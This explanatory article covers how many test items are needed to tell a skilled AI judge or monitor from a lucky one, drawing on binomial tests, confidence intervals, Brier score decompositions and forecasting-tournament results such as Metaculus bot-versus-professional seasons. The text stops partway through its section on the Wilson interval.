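# How many test items it takes to tell a skilled AI judge from a lucky one

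## What does it mean for an AI judge to be skilled or lucky?

An AI judge is an AI model that grades, compares or flags the output of another model or of a person. Most are large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, and they are appealing because they can work through thousands of answers without human graders. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists three common formats. The judge may score one answer, for example from 1 to 10, pick the better of two answers, or rate an answer against a reference answer. The reference answer helps on factual questions where the judge's own knowledge is unreliable.

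In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) used AI judges to check the health advice in Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries at the top of search results. Physicians had written 41,180 criteria for these summaries, such as stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 decided which criteria each summary met.

A monitor is an AI judge that flags rare bad cases among mostly harmless ones. In the tests in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), a monitor reads a model's output and tries to predict some property of an agent's action, such as whether it might be harmful. (An agent is a model that takes actions rather than only answering questions.) On one of the datasets, the model never misbehaved, so the monitor had no bad cases to flag.

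People usually find out how many mistakes judges and monitors make by running a test, which is a set of items. Each item is a case on which the judge gives a verdict or a probability, and each has a gold label, the answer that the testers treat as correct. People usually set the gold labels, but sometimes the testers build the items so that they know the right answer in advance.

### Twelve right out of fifteen

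Suppose a judge labels 15 answers "good" or "bad" and matches the gold label on 12 of them, or 80%. If the judge had flipped a fair coin for each answer instead, there would be 2¹⁵ = 32,768 equally likely sequences of right and wrong verdicts. The number of sequences with exactly k right is the binomial coefficient 15! / (k! (15 − k)!), which is 455 for 12 right, 105 for 13, 15 for 14 and 1 for 15. These add up to 576 sequences, so the chance of getting at least 12 right by coin flips is 576 / 32,768, or about 1.8%.

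Statisticians call this 1.8% a p-value, the chance that luck alone would produce a result at least as good as the one observed. By custom, a p-value under 5% counts as evidence against luck. Twelve is the lowest score on this test with a p-value below 5%, since coin flips would get 11 or more right 5.9% of the time.

The chance that a judge that passes the test is only guessing depends on what sort of judges take it, so the p-value alone doesn't give that chance. Suppose nine in ten candidates do no better than guessing and the tenth has a true accuracy of 80%. The guessers pass 1.8% of the time and the good judges 65% of the time, so about one in five of the judges that pass is still a guesser.

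The 65% is the test's power, the chance that a test of a given size detects a real difference. It comes from the same count, with each right verdict weighted 0.8 and each wrong one 0.2. A judge that is right 80% of the time fails this test about a third of the time, and one that is right 70% of the time fails it in 70% of attempts. A small test can therefore pass a lucky judge or fail a skilled one, and a failure on 15 items is poor evidence that a judge has no skill.

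A coin flip is not always the right baseline. If 80% of the answers are good, a judge that approves everything is right 80% of the time without reading anything. It will score 12 or more out of 15 just as often as a judge that reads the answers and is right 80% of the time. Adding items won't separate their scores, because both judges have an accuracy of 80%.

### A score from a sample of items

The 15 items matter only as a sample of the many items the judge could be given. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as random draws from a much larger, unseen population. The score that matters is the judge's average over that whole population. The test score estimates this average, and another draw of items would have given another estimate.

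The standard error is the typical distance between a judge's test score and its true accuracy. When each verdict is either right or wrong, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of verdicts that are right and n is the number of items. The 95% confidence interval is roughly the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. If the test were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals computed this way would contain the true accuracy.

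For 12 right out of 15, the standard error is 10 percentage points, and the interval runs from 60% to just over 100%. The upper end is impossible, which shows that this formula, based on the bell curve, works badly with so few items. Wilson's interval, which works better for small samples, runs from 55% to 93%.

HallOumi, a second judge in the study by Agnoli and colleagues, is a better example. It is an open model that decides whether a web page supports a statement that cites it. The researchers labelled 100 statements by hand, and HallOumi agreed with them on 81. The standard error is √(0.81 × 0.19/100), or 3.9 points, and the interval is about 73% to 89%. The whole interval is above the 50% expected from coin flips. It is also above the 67% that a judge would have scored by always answering "supported", since the human coders found 67 of the 100 statements supported.

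The researchers then used those 100 statements to correct HallOumi's verdicts on 12,175 others. HallOumi had found 47.1% of them supported. The corrected estimate was 56.7%, with an interval from 45.3% to 68.6%. If the 12,175 verdicts had been free of error, the interval would have been about two points wide, so nearly all of its 23-point width comes from the small hand-labelled check. According to *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), evaluations that use an AI judge typically give a single figure with no interval.

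### Often right, discriminating, calibrated

"The judge is good" can mean several things, and a test large enough for one may be far too small for another.

The simplest claim about a judge is that it is accurate, meaning that it is often right. Every item counts toward measuring accuracy, so with 100 items the standard error is at most 5 percentage points.

Discrimination is how well a judge's scores separate bad cases from harmless ones. One common measure is the AUC, the chance that a random bad case gets a higher suspicion score than a random harmless one, with ties counting half. The AUC is 0.5 for a judge that cannot tell them apart and 1 for a perfect judge. For a monitor that only flags or stays silent, the measures are the hit rate (the share of bad cases flagged) and the false-alarm rate (the share of harmless cases flagged). If only 10 of 100 test items are bad, the hit rate is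 calculated from those 10, so a hit rate of 80% has a standard error of 13 percentage points.

A judge is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the cases it gives 70% turn out true. To check this, testers usually sort the items into bins by stated probability and compare the average stated probability in each bin with the share of items that turned out true. The average gap across bins is the expected calibration error, or ECE. If 100 items are spread evenly over ten bins, each bin's observed frequency rests on 10 items and has a standard error of up to 16 percentage points, so even a perfectly calibrated judge will show gaps.

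The last two properties can come apart completely. Take 100 answers, of which 60 are good. Judge A gives every answer the same probability of being good:

| Gold label | Number of answers | Judge A's probability of "good" |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 60 | 60% |
| Bad | 40 | 60% |

Judge A is perfectly calibrated, since 60% of the answers given 60% are good. It is also useless for telling one answer from another, and its AUC is 0.5. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, call such a forecaster a base rate judge. Judge B is the reverse:

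| Gold label | Number of answers | Judge B's probability of "good" |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 60 | 30% |
| Bad | 40 | 10% |

Every good answer gets a higher probability than every bad one, so the AUC is 1. But the probabilities are badly wrong. All the answers given 30% are good, and anyone who trusted the probabilities would reject them.

Judge B is easier to repair. Zhu and Ebert, who work on weather forecasts, point out that a statistical correction can always fix calibration after the fact but cannot add discrimination. Someone who learns that Judge B's 30% means "good" and its 10% means "bad" has a perfect judge. Relabelling Judge A's scores won't help, because it gives the same number every time.

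### Scores that reward honest probabilities

A judge that states probabilities needs a score that uses them, such as the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, so lower scores are better. A judge that gives a claim a 90% probability scores 0.01 if the claim is true and 0.81 if it is false. One that always gives 50% scores 0.25 either way.

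The squaring is there for a reason. Suppose an answer has a true probability p of being good and the judge states q. The expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term on the right does not depend on the judge. The second is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so the judge does best by stating the true probability. A score is proper if stating the true probability is a best choice, and strictly proper if it is the only best choice. The gap without the square is not proper, because a judge can improve its expected score by exaggerating. With p = 0.7, stating 70% gives an expected gap of 0.42, while stating 100% gives 0.30.

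Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau devised the score to stop forecasters from tailoring their forecasts to the scoring system. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) works through ten rain forecasts, for occasions on which it rained three times. The forecasts scored 0.19, while stating 30% every time would have scored 0.42. Brier counted the squared gap for both "rain" and "no rain", so these scores are halved to 0.095 and 0.21 on the scale used here.

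The other common choice is the log score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. It is also strictly proper, but it penalizes confident errors much more heavily. A judge that gives 99% to something false gets a Brier score of 0.98, close to the maximum of 1. Its log score is 4.6, and at 100% it would be infinite. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, reports that when a mathematics department switched its football prediction tournament to log scores, some players put 100% on a single outcome near the end and finished on minus infinity (the tournament counted higher scores as better).

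Those players had a motive, because a proper score encourages honest forecasts only if the reward is proportional to the score. MacKay explains that a prize for first place gives a forecaster in third place a reason to gamble. The choice of score also matters. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, note that two proper scores can rank the same imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. All proper scores rank the true probabilities first, but they differ in which kinds of error they penalize more.

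### What the Brier score is made of

One number for overall quality hides the difference between Judge A and Judge B. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to take the Brier score apart so that the difference is visible. Group the items by the probability the judge stated. Let f be the share of all items that are good, n the number of items, and, in group k, let qₖ be the stated probability, fₖ the share that is good and nₖ the number of items. Then

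Brier score = f(1 − f) + Σ (nₖ/n)(qₖ − fₖ)² − Σ (nₖ/n)(fₖ − f)²

The terms are uncertainty, reliability and resolution, in that order. Uncertainty depends only on the items, so it is the same for every judge that takes the test. Reliability measures calibration and, despite its name, lower is better. Resolution measures discrimination and is subtracted, so higher is better.

*An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) gives a proof in two steps. First, the average squared gap within a group is fₖ(1 − fₖ) + (qₖ − fₖ)², by the same algebra that showed the score to be proper. Second, each term is averaged over the groups. The average of (qₖ − fₖ)² is reliability. The other term, fₖ(1 − fₖ), is the variance of the outcomes within a group, and by the law of total variance its average equals the overall variance, f(1 − f), minus resolution, which is the variance between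 groups.

A third judge, C, is a more realistic example. It gives 50 of the same 100 answers a 90% chance of being good, and 40 of them are. It gives the other 50 a 30% chance, and 20 of them are good. Its high forecast is 10 points too high and its low forecast is 10 points too low, so reliability is 0.1² = 0.01. The two groups have 80% and 40% good answers, each 20 points from the overall 60%, so resolution is 0.2² = 0.04. Uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

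| Judge | Uncertainty | Reliability (lower is better) | Resolution (higher is better) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| B | 0.24 | 0.298 | 0.24 | 0.298 |
| C | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.21 |

Judge B separates the answers perfectly but still comes last. According to *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013), a forecast is useful only if its resolution exceeds its reliability term, which means that it scores better than always forecasting the base rate. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, extended this decomposition from the Brier score to strictly proper scores for outcomes with any finite number of categories.

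Someone who checks only calibration can make a judge worse while believing they have improved it. *Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) re-examined image classifiers that other researchers had recalibrated by sorting the stated probabilities into bins and replacing each one with the frequency observed in its bin. On a dataset with 100 kinds of image, the miscalibration term fell to less than a tenth of its former size, but accuracy also fell, from 77.5% to 48.3%, because the binning had erased most of the differences between likely and unlikely classes. A smoother method in the same study lowered miscalibration somewhat and kept accuracy at 77.3%.

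### Why half the error takes four times the items

The standard error of a judge's measured accuracy is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of test items, n. A single verdict, scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong, has variance p(1 − p), where p is the probability that it is right. If the items are independent, their variances add, so the number right out of n has variance np(1 − p). Dividing that number by n gives the share right and divides the variance by n², which leaves p(1 − p)/n. The standard error is the square root of this, so halving it takes four times as many items, and one more decimal place of precision takes a hundred times as many.

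For a judge that is right 80% of the time, the 95% interval is about 8 points either side of the score with 100 items, 4 points with 400 and 2 points with 1,600. Real tests follow this pattern only roughly. In *MeditronFO* (2026), the model Gemma-4-31B judged health answers against 29,511 physician-labelled judgements. Its macro F1, which averages performance over the two possible verdicts, was 0.698, with an interval from 0.692 to 0.705. HallOumi's interval from 100 statements was about 12 times as wide. Based on the item counts alone, it would have been 17 times as wide, but the two tests used different measures, and the 29,511 judgements came from only 3,671 conversations.

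Judgements from one conversation tend to be right or wrong together, so they carry less information than the same number of independent ones. The effective sample size is the number of independent items that would give the same precision as the items used. Fifteen rewordings of one question may have an effective sample size close to 1.

Running the judge again on the same items can't replace testing it on new ones. Miller splits the variance of a score into a part from the choice of questions and a part from randomness in the model's answers. In a worked example with difficulty spread evenly from impossible to trivial, asking every question twice cuts the variance by a third. More repeats can never cut it by more than two thirds, because they don't reduce the part from the choice of questions.

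The rule covers any average over independent items, including the Brier score, with the standard deviation of the per-item scores in place of √(p(1 − p)). Judge C's advantage over Judge A, which says 60% to everything, was 0.24 − 0.21 = 0.03. A paired comparison can test whether 100 items are enough to establish that advantage. It scores both judges on the same items and takes the difference on each item, which cancels whatever is common to both. Those differences have a standard deviation of 0.27, which gives a standard error of 0.027 over 100 items. The advantage is barely larger than its standard error, so the 95% interval includes zero. It takes about 310 items for the interval around an advantage of 0.03 to exclude zero, and even then a fresh test would detect an advantage of that size only about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time (80% power) takes roughly 630 items.

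## How many questions separate a good forecaster from a lucky one?

Researchers have studied the problem of telling skill from luck for longer in forecasting tournaments than in tests of AI judges. Each entrant gives probabilities for future events, such as football results, and the organisers score them once the outcomes are known. A question corresponds to a test item, and its outcome corresponds to the gold label. The arithmetic is the same, so the numbers below also apply to an AI judge that estimates the probability that each answer is good.

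### Skill is squared, luck is not

Suppose an event has a true probability p of happening. One forecaster says q and another says q′. Let X be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The first forecaster's Brier score minus the second's is

(q − X)² − (q′ − X)² = q² − q′² − 2X(q − q′)

The X² terms cancel, so the outcome enters only through X times a constant. X has variance p(1 − p), and multiplying a quantity by a constant multiplies its variance by the square of the constant. The variance of the difference on one question is therefore

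4p(1 − p)(q − q′)²

This variance measures the luck. The difference in skill is the gap between the two expected scores. As the proof that the Brier score is proper showed, each of these is p(1 − p) plus the square of the forecaster's own error, so the gap is

(q − p)² − (q′ − p)²

If the second forecaster is perfect, so that q′ = p, and the first is off by d, the expected gap is d². The standard deviation of the difference on a single question is 2d√(p(1 − p)), which is d when p = 0.5. Halving the error quarters the expected gap but only halves the standard deviation, so luck matters more when the forecasters are better. At p = 0.5, an error of 10 percentage points gives an expected gap of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.1, ten times as large.

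In MacKay's example, the expected gap between the forecasters stays at 0.01 however many questions they answer, while the standard deviation of their average difference shrinks as 0.1/√n, where n is the number of questions. After 100 questions both are 0.01, so the worse forecaster finishes ahead if chance shifts the average difference by more than one standard deviation in their favour, which happens 16% of the time. After 400 questions, the shift must exceed two standard deviations, which happens about 2% of the time.

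Coin flips give the same answer. Suppose one forecaster always gives heads a 50% chance and another always gives it 60%, and the coin is fair. Relative to the first forecaster, the second gains 0.09 on every head and loses 0.11 on every tail. Over 100 flips, the second finishes ahead if more than 55 are heads, which happens in 13.6% of runs. Another 4.8% of runs have exactly 55 heads and end in a tie, and counting each tie as half a win brings the total to 16%.

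### Being ahead and being shown to be ahead

After 100 questions, the perfect forecaster is ahead 84% of the time. But an organiser who sees only the scores doesn't know which forecaster is perfect, and so needs a lead too large to attribute to luck. In a one-sided 5% test, which looks for a lead in one direction only, the lead must exceed 1.645 standard errors. On 100 questions that is 0.0164, well above the true gap of 0.01, and the perfect forecaster gets a lead that large only 26% of the time.

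For 80% power, the expected lead must be 1.645 + 0.842 = 2.487 standard errors. Setting d² = 2.487 × d/√n gives n = 6.18/d², or about 620 questions for an error of 10 points.

| Questions | Chance that the perfect forecaster is ahead | Chance that the lead is significant |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 69% | 13% |
| 100 | 84% | 26% |
| 400 | 98% | 64% |
| 620 | 99% | 80% |

When a small tournament produces a clear winner, the measured lead will be too large. A lead on 100 questions must be at least 0.0164 to be statistically significant, so any significant lead overstates the true gap of 0.01 by at least 64%.

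The number of questions needed rises quickly as the error gets smaller. It takes about 155 questions to detect an error of 20 points and about 2,470 to detect one of 5 points. The number also depends on how uncertain the events are. If every event has a true probability of 90%, the factor 4p(1 − p) falls from 1 to 0.36, and detecting an error of 10 points takes about 220 questions instead of 620.

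Nobody knows p outside a simulation, but 4p(1 − p) is never more than 1. MacKay uses this to show that the standard deviation of the difference between two average scores is at most δ/√n, where n is the number of questions and δ is the typical (root-mean-square) difference between the two forecasters' probabilities. If δ is 10 percentage points and there are 100 questions, the standard deviation is at most 0.01, so a lead of more than 0.02 is more than two standard deviations. MacKay offers 0.02 as a rule of thumb for when the winner is almost certainly the better forecaster.

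Few real contests can reliably tell a good forecaster from a lucky one. MacKay won the York mathematics department's prediction tournament for the 2010 World Cup, which had 64 matches, by 0.002. The runner-up submitted probabilities taken from bookmakers' odds. In both of the York tournaments that used the Brier score, less than 0.01 separated first place from third, and MacKay concludes that the winner was probably lucky each time.

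### How many predictions it takes to beat a market

The same variance gives a sample size for any pair of forecasters, including an AI system and a betting market. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, describe a benchmark in which AI agents forecast yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. An agent's edge is the market's Brier score minus the agent's. The number of predictions needed to detect it is

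n ≈ 6.18 × 4p(1 − p) × (gap between agent and market)² / edge²

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov assume that p is 0.5, that the agent's probability typically differs from the market price by 15 points, and that the questions are independent. For a one-sided 5% test with 80% power, the formula then becomes n ≈ 0.139 / edge².

The first two columns below come from the paper. The other two show what each edge would imply if the market and the agent made the same errors on every question.

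| Edge over the market | Predictions needed | Market's error | Agent's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 5,567 | 9 points | 6 points, in the opposite direction |
| 0.01 | 1,392 | 11 points | 4 points, in the opposite direction |
| 0.02 | 348 | 14 points | 1 point, in the opposite direction |
| 0.03 | 155 | 18 points | 3 points, in the same direction |
| 0.05 | 56 | 24 points | 9 points, in the same direction |
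| 0.10 | 14 | 41 points | 26 points, in the same direction |

The row for 0.01 lists 1,392 predictions, but MacKay's perfect forecaster needed only 620 with the same advantage. The agent needs more because its forecasts differ from the market's by 15 points and overshoot the truth, while MacKay's two forecasters differ by only 10. The wider gap makes the difference in scores vary more by chance without increasing the agent's average advantage.

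The small numbers at the bottom of the table are not much use in practice, since they apply only when the market is wrong by 24 or 41 points on question after question. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov expect edges of about 0.01 to 0.03 over a busy market. They recommend at least 140 predictions before drawing any conclusion about how agents rank. By their formula, an agent with an edge of 0.02 would show a significant lead slightly less than half the time after 140 predictions.

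The benchmark's leaderboard is simulated. It uses names such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 as placeholders for models the benchmark is due to test later, so the scores illustrate the formula but are not evidence about any real model. The top simulated agent drew on the true probabilities, yet after 350 predictions its edge was 0.005 with a standard error of 0.0036, which is not statistically significant.

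### Simulated contests

The formulas so far hold the true probability and the size of the error fixed. *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, an article in the journal of the forecasting site Metaculus, varies both. It draws 1,000 true probabilities evenly between 0 and 1, then draws an outcome for each. A perfect forecaster states the true probabilities, and noisy forecasters state them with random errors of four different sizes added. The article scores every forecaster with the log score and compares each noisy forecaster with the perfect one in a paired t-test (a standard test of whether an average difference is zero). It repeats the simulation 1,000 times.

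The errors were added to the log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), because the same change in probability matters more near 0% or 100% than near 50%. Moving from 50% to 55% raises the odds only from 1:1 to about 1.2:1, while moving from 94.5% to 99.5% raises them from about 17:1 to 199:1. A forecaster with a noise level of 0.5 on the log-odds scale was off by an average of 6.5 percentage points.

Even with 100 questions and a fairly large difference in skill, the test found a significant difference less than half the time. The better forecaster finished ahead more often than that. Over 50 questions, the noisiest forecaster (noise level 1) beat the perfect one about 8% of the time, and a forecaster with half as much noise beat it about 24% of the time.

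One reader objected that if 100 questions can't separate two forecasters, the difference may be too small to matter. The author replied that being consistently off by 10 points does matter. Whether it does depends on how often someone will use the forecasts. An advantage of 0.01 in Brier score would be hard to notice over a handful of decisions, but an AI judge may grade hundreds of thousands of answers, and a small advantage on each one adds up.

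*Wisdom of the crowds forecasting the 2018 FIFA Men's World Cup* (Inácio, Izbicki and colleagues, 2020) uses forecasts from a real contest in which 57 entrants gave probabilities for all 64 matches of the tournament. The winner was a statistical model called Esportes em Números. The researchers treated its probabilities as the truth, simulated the results of the 64 matches 100,000 times and rescored every entrant each time. This made Esportes em Números the best forecaster by construction, but it won only 28% of the simulated contests, and its average finishing position was 4.7.

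They then lengthened the contest by drawing repeatedly from the original 64 matches. Esportes em Números needed about 576 matches for a 95% chance of winning. When the true probabilities came instead from the third-placed entry, an average of betting sites' odds, that entry won only 5.8% of the 64-match contests and needed about 1,024 matches for a 95% chance. Its forecasts were probably closer to those of its rivals, which would make the difference in skill smaller and harder to detect.

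The 576 is close to the 620 in MacKay's case partly by coincidence. Inácio and colleagues asked how long it takes the best of 57 entrants to finish first, while 620 is the number needed to show a significant lead over one rival. Having more entrants adds another source of luck, which the mathematician David Aldous has studied by simulation.

### Forecasting skill lasts

Despite these results, people who forecast well on one set of questions tend to do well on the next, which suggests that tournaments don't mostly reward luck. Much of the evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that entered a tournament launched in 2011 by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. At the end of each season, which lasted about nine months and had over 100 questions, the project named its best performers superforecasters.

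*Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) reviews how well past accuracy predicts later accuracy. In one analysis, researchers took 515 Good Judgment forecasters, who had answered an average of 43 questions each, and randomly split the questions into two halves. Forecasters' scores on the two halves had a correlation of 0.75 (0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one), which is high for about 21 questions per half.

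The correlation between forecasters' ranks was lower from one season to the next, at 0.37 between the second and third seasons and 0.44 between the third and fourth. The random halves came from the same seasons, so a forecaster who was putting in a lot of effort would have done well on both. Effort and the kinds of question can change by the next season. Where people traded in a prediction market instead of stating probabilities, the correlations between their earnings ranks were only 0.25 and 0.18, so the scoring method also affects how much the ranks depend on luck.

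A later IARPA tournament, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, gave similar results. The correlation between scores on two sets of questions was 0.36 among 326 volunteers and 0.54 among 547 paid online workers. The volunteers had tried only about 14 of the 188 questions on average, so their low correlation is not surprising. Among the volunteers, a record of activity and accuracy over the first 20 questions predicted later accuracy better than tests of intelligence, thinking style and political knowledge. The most useful part of that record was the number of forecasts a person had made. Accuracy became the best predictor only after about 40 questions.

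For organisers with enough resources, Atanasov and Himmelstein recommend starting with thousands of forecasters, asking 100 or more questions and keeping the top 2%.

### Why 100 questions can be enough

The rule of 100 questions applies to ranking forecasters whose skill varies widely. The figures of 600 or more are for telling apart two forecasters of similar skill, which is much harder.

Suppose every event has a true probability of 50%, and forecasters err upwards or downwards at random, independently of one another. If one forecaster is always off by 5 percentage points and another by 30, the expected gap between their Brier scores is 0.3² − 0.05² = 0.0875, and detecting it with 80% power takes about 75 questions. If the second forecaster is off by only 10 points, the gap falls to 0.0075 and detecting it takes about 1,370 questions. A tournament open to thousands of volunteers contains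 many pairs with gaps as large as the first, but the gaps among the top few places are mostly as small as the second.

Picking the top 2% works as long as the chosen group is better than the rest on average, even if its members are ranked in the wrong order. If scores are normally distributed, the top 2% average about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean in the season they qualify. If the correlation between seasons is 0.4, their expected average in the next season is roughly 0.4 × 2.4, or about 1 standard deviation above the mean. More than half of their apparent advantage was luck, but the rest is a large and lasting difference in skill.

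For AI judges, this means 100 items can identify a poor judge in a mixed set of candidates but are unlikely to show which of the two best is better. These counts assume that the questions are independent, and tests with related questions need more of them.

### Bots against professionals

Metaculus has run both kinds of comparison with AI systems. Since 2024 its tournaments have set a team of the best AI forecasting bots, usually ten of them, against a team of ten professional forecasters, or Pros, chosen for their record on the site. Each team's forecast combines those of its members. On a yes-or-no question, the head-to-head score is

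100 × ln(bots' probability of what happened / Pros' probability of what happened)

A negative score means the Pros did better. If the bots gave a 60% probability to what happened and the Pros gave 66%, the score is −9.5.

A forecaster can gain many points on a single question by luck. In late 2024, the Pros and the bot team forecast whether Nvidia would be the world's most valuable company at the end of the year. The Pros gave this a 72% chance. The bot team, which was a single bot that season, gave it 3%, apparently because it had put Nvidia's value at $1.2 trillion instead of $3.6 trillion. Nvidia did not finish first, so the bot gained 124 points despite this error. Those points raised its average over the season's 96 questions by about 1.3 points.

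*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores for all six seasons in which the two teams competed. Metaculus published the intervals for the first five seasons in its earlier reports.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
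| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 (worked out from the p-value) |

About 90 to 100 questions were more than enough to detect the large gaps. In the April–June 2025 season, the per-question difference between the teams had a standard deviation of about 42 points, so about 35 questions would have given 80% power to detect the average gap of 20 points. The bots' score rose by 18.8 points between that season and spring 2026, with a standard error of about 4.7. Luck is a poor explanation for that rise, although the two seasons used different questions.

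Which team was better in spring 2026 is much harder to say. The interval extends 3.62 points on either side of −1.25. With 99 questions, a 95% interval extends 1.98 standard errors each way, so the standard error is 1.82 and the standard deviation per question is 1.82 × √99, or about 18.15. A two-sided test, which allows for either team being better, replaces the factor 6.18 with (1.96 + 0.842)² = 7.85. The number of questions needed to confirm a gap of 1.25 points with 80% power is then

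n = 7.85 × (18.15 / 1.25)² ≈ 1,650

That is nearly 17 seasons of the same length. With 99 questions, the tournament had 80% power to detect only gaps of about 5 points or more.

The Pros scored better on 64% of the spring questions. If the two teams had been equally likely to win each question, a share that high would have come up less than 1% of the time. But a team can win most of the questions and still forecast worse. Suppose each event has a one-in-three chance of happening. A forecaster who always says 20% will beat one who correctly says 33% whenever the event doesn't happen, which is about two thirds of the time. The first forecaster will lose by more on the remaining third and have the worse average. Many of the bots' wins in the spring were by larger margins than the Pros' wins.

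### No significant difference is not parity

A test of this size can easily miss a real difference, so the spring result doesn't establish a tie. The interval shows how large the difference could be. On events with a true probability of 50%, a forecaster who is off by about 8 percentage points scores 1.25 points per question lower than a perfect one. The gap is 2.37 points for an error of 11 percentage points and 4.87 for an error of 15. The spring data are therefore compatible with a Pro advantage as large as a perfect forecaster's over one who is off by 15 percentage points, or a bot advantage as large as a perfect forecaster's over one who is off by 11.

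To support a claim of parity, the organisers would first have to say how small a gap counts as equal, then show that the true gap is smaller than that in both directions. If they chose 2 points, the teams really were equal, and scores varied as much as in spring 2026, they would need about 700 questions for 80% power. The same caution applies to the Forecasting Research Institute's post about its own benchmark, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, because de Neufville (2026) explains "parity" there as being statistically indistinguishable (*Tetlock Among the Machines*).

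In the summer 2026 season, the Pros led by 0.26 points, which was not statistically significant (two-sided p = 0.935). The gap had narrowed since spring, but that change was not significant either (p = 0.784). Wilson reports that four of the ten Pros still beat every individual bot, compared with nine in spring.

A gap of 0.26 with a p-value of 0.935 implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, compared with 1.8 in spring. The closest result so far therefore came from a less precise test, and confirming a gap that small would take more than a thousand times as many questions as the season had. If the true gap was the same in both 2026 seasons, pooling them with more weight on the more precise one gives an estimate of −1.0, with an interval from about −4.1 to 2.1. Adding the extra season narrowed the spring interval by only about a seventh.

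## How many items show that a judge is accurate, or better than another judge?

The arithmetic of forecasting tournaments also applies to AI judges, but it usually takes fewer items to show that a good judge is accurate. Forecasters predict events that are uncertain even to the best of them. If an event has a true probability of 60%, a forecaster who knows this and has to answer yes or no will be right 60% of the time, and nobody can do better. A judge's items usually have settled answers. For example, a careful reader can tell whether a health summary mentions that antibiotics don't treat viral infections. A good judge can be right on 90% or 95% of such items, and it takes few items to distinguish that accuracy from the 50% expected from guessing.

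Luck still affects a judge's score, because the judge may happen to get easy items. Some items also have no settled answer. When people disagree about which of two replies is more helpful, even an excellent judge will often differ from the gold label, which makes it more like the forecaster.

### Beating a baseline

The least demanding claim about a judge is that it beats some baseline, such as a coin flip. Let p₀ be the baseline's accuracy and p the judge's true accuracy. For a one-sided 5% test with 80% power, the number of items is

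n = [ (1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 √(p(1 − p))) / (p − p₀) ]²

As in the forecasting formula, 1.645 comes from the 5% test and 0.842 from the 80% power. The two square roots are the standard deviations of a single verdict, the first at the baseline's accuracy and the second at the judge's.

| Judge's true accuracy | Items needed to beat a coin flip |
|---|---|
| 90% | 8 |
| 80% | 15 |
| 70% | 37 |
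| 60% | 150 |
| 55% | 620 |

A perfect forecaster also needs 620 questions, the number in the last row, to show a lead over a rival who is off by 10 points. The numbers match because in both cases the average advantage on one item is about a tenth of its standard deviation.

The formula relies on the bell curve, so it is only rough for small numbers of items. The earlier 15-item test had a power of only 65% for a judge that is right 80% of the time, because no pass mark on 15 items gives a false-positive rate of exactly 5%, and the closest rate below 5% is much lower. With 16 items and a pass mark of 12, the power is 79.8%. With 18 items and a pass mark of 13, it is 87%.

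A coin flip is often too easy a baseline. If approving every answer would score 80%, a judge with a true accuracy of 90% needs about 83 items to show that it does better, and one at 85% needs about 370. HallOumi, the citation judge, had a baseline of 67%. If its true accuracy was the 81% it scored, about 62 of its 100 labelled statements would have given an 80% chance of showing that it beat that baseline.

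### Measuring accuracy to within a few points

It takes many more items to find out how accurate a judge is. For a 95% interval that extends w on either side of the score, the number of items is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / w²

| True accuracy | Within 5 points | Within 2 points | Within 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 380 | 2,400 | 9,600 |
| 80% | 250 | 1,540 | 6,150 |
| 90% | 140 | 860 | 3,460 |
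| 95% | 73 | 460 | 1,820 |

Fifteen items may be enough to show that a judge with 80% accuracy isn't guessing, but it takes about 250 to place its accuracy between 75% and 85%. The extra precision matters to anyone who plans to use the judge, because a judge with 75% accuracy makes five mistakes for every three made by one with 85%. Testers who have no idea how accurate the judge will be can plan with the 50% row, which requires the most items.

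Published charts can make a score look more precise than it is. Arawjo's post *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* points out that AI labs commonly draw error bars of one standard error on either side of a score. These bars contain the true value only about 68% of the time. Doubling their length raises that to about 95%.

### Why the textbook interval fails on small sets

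The score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors is called the Wald interval. Its weakness is that the standard error is calculated from the observed score. If a judge gets every item right, the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point at 100%. This happens often on small sets. A judge with a true accuracy of 95% gets 20 out of 20 right 36% of the time.

The Wilson interval avoids this problem. It contains every candidate accuracy p that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, where the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n) for that candidate. A perfect score no longer gives a standard error of zero, because each candidate below 100% has its own. If s is the observed score and z is 1.96, the ends of the interval are

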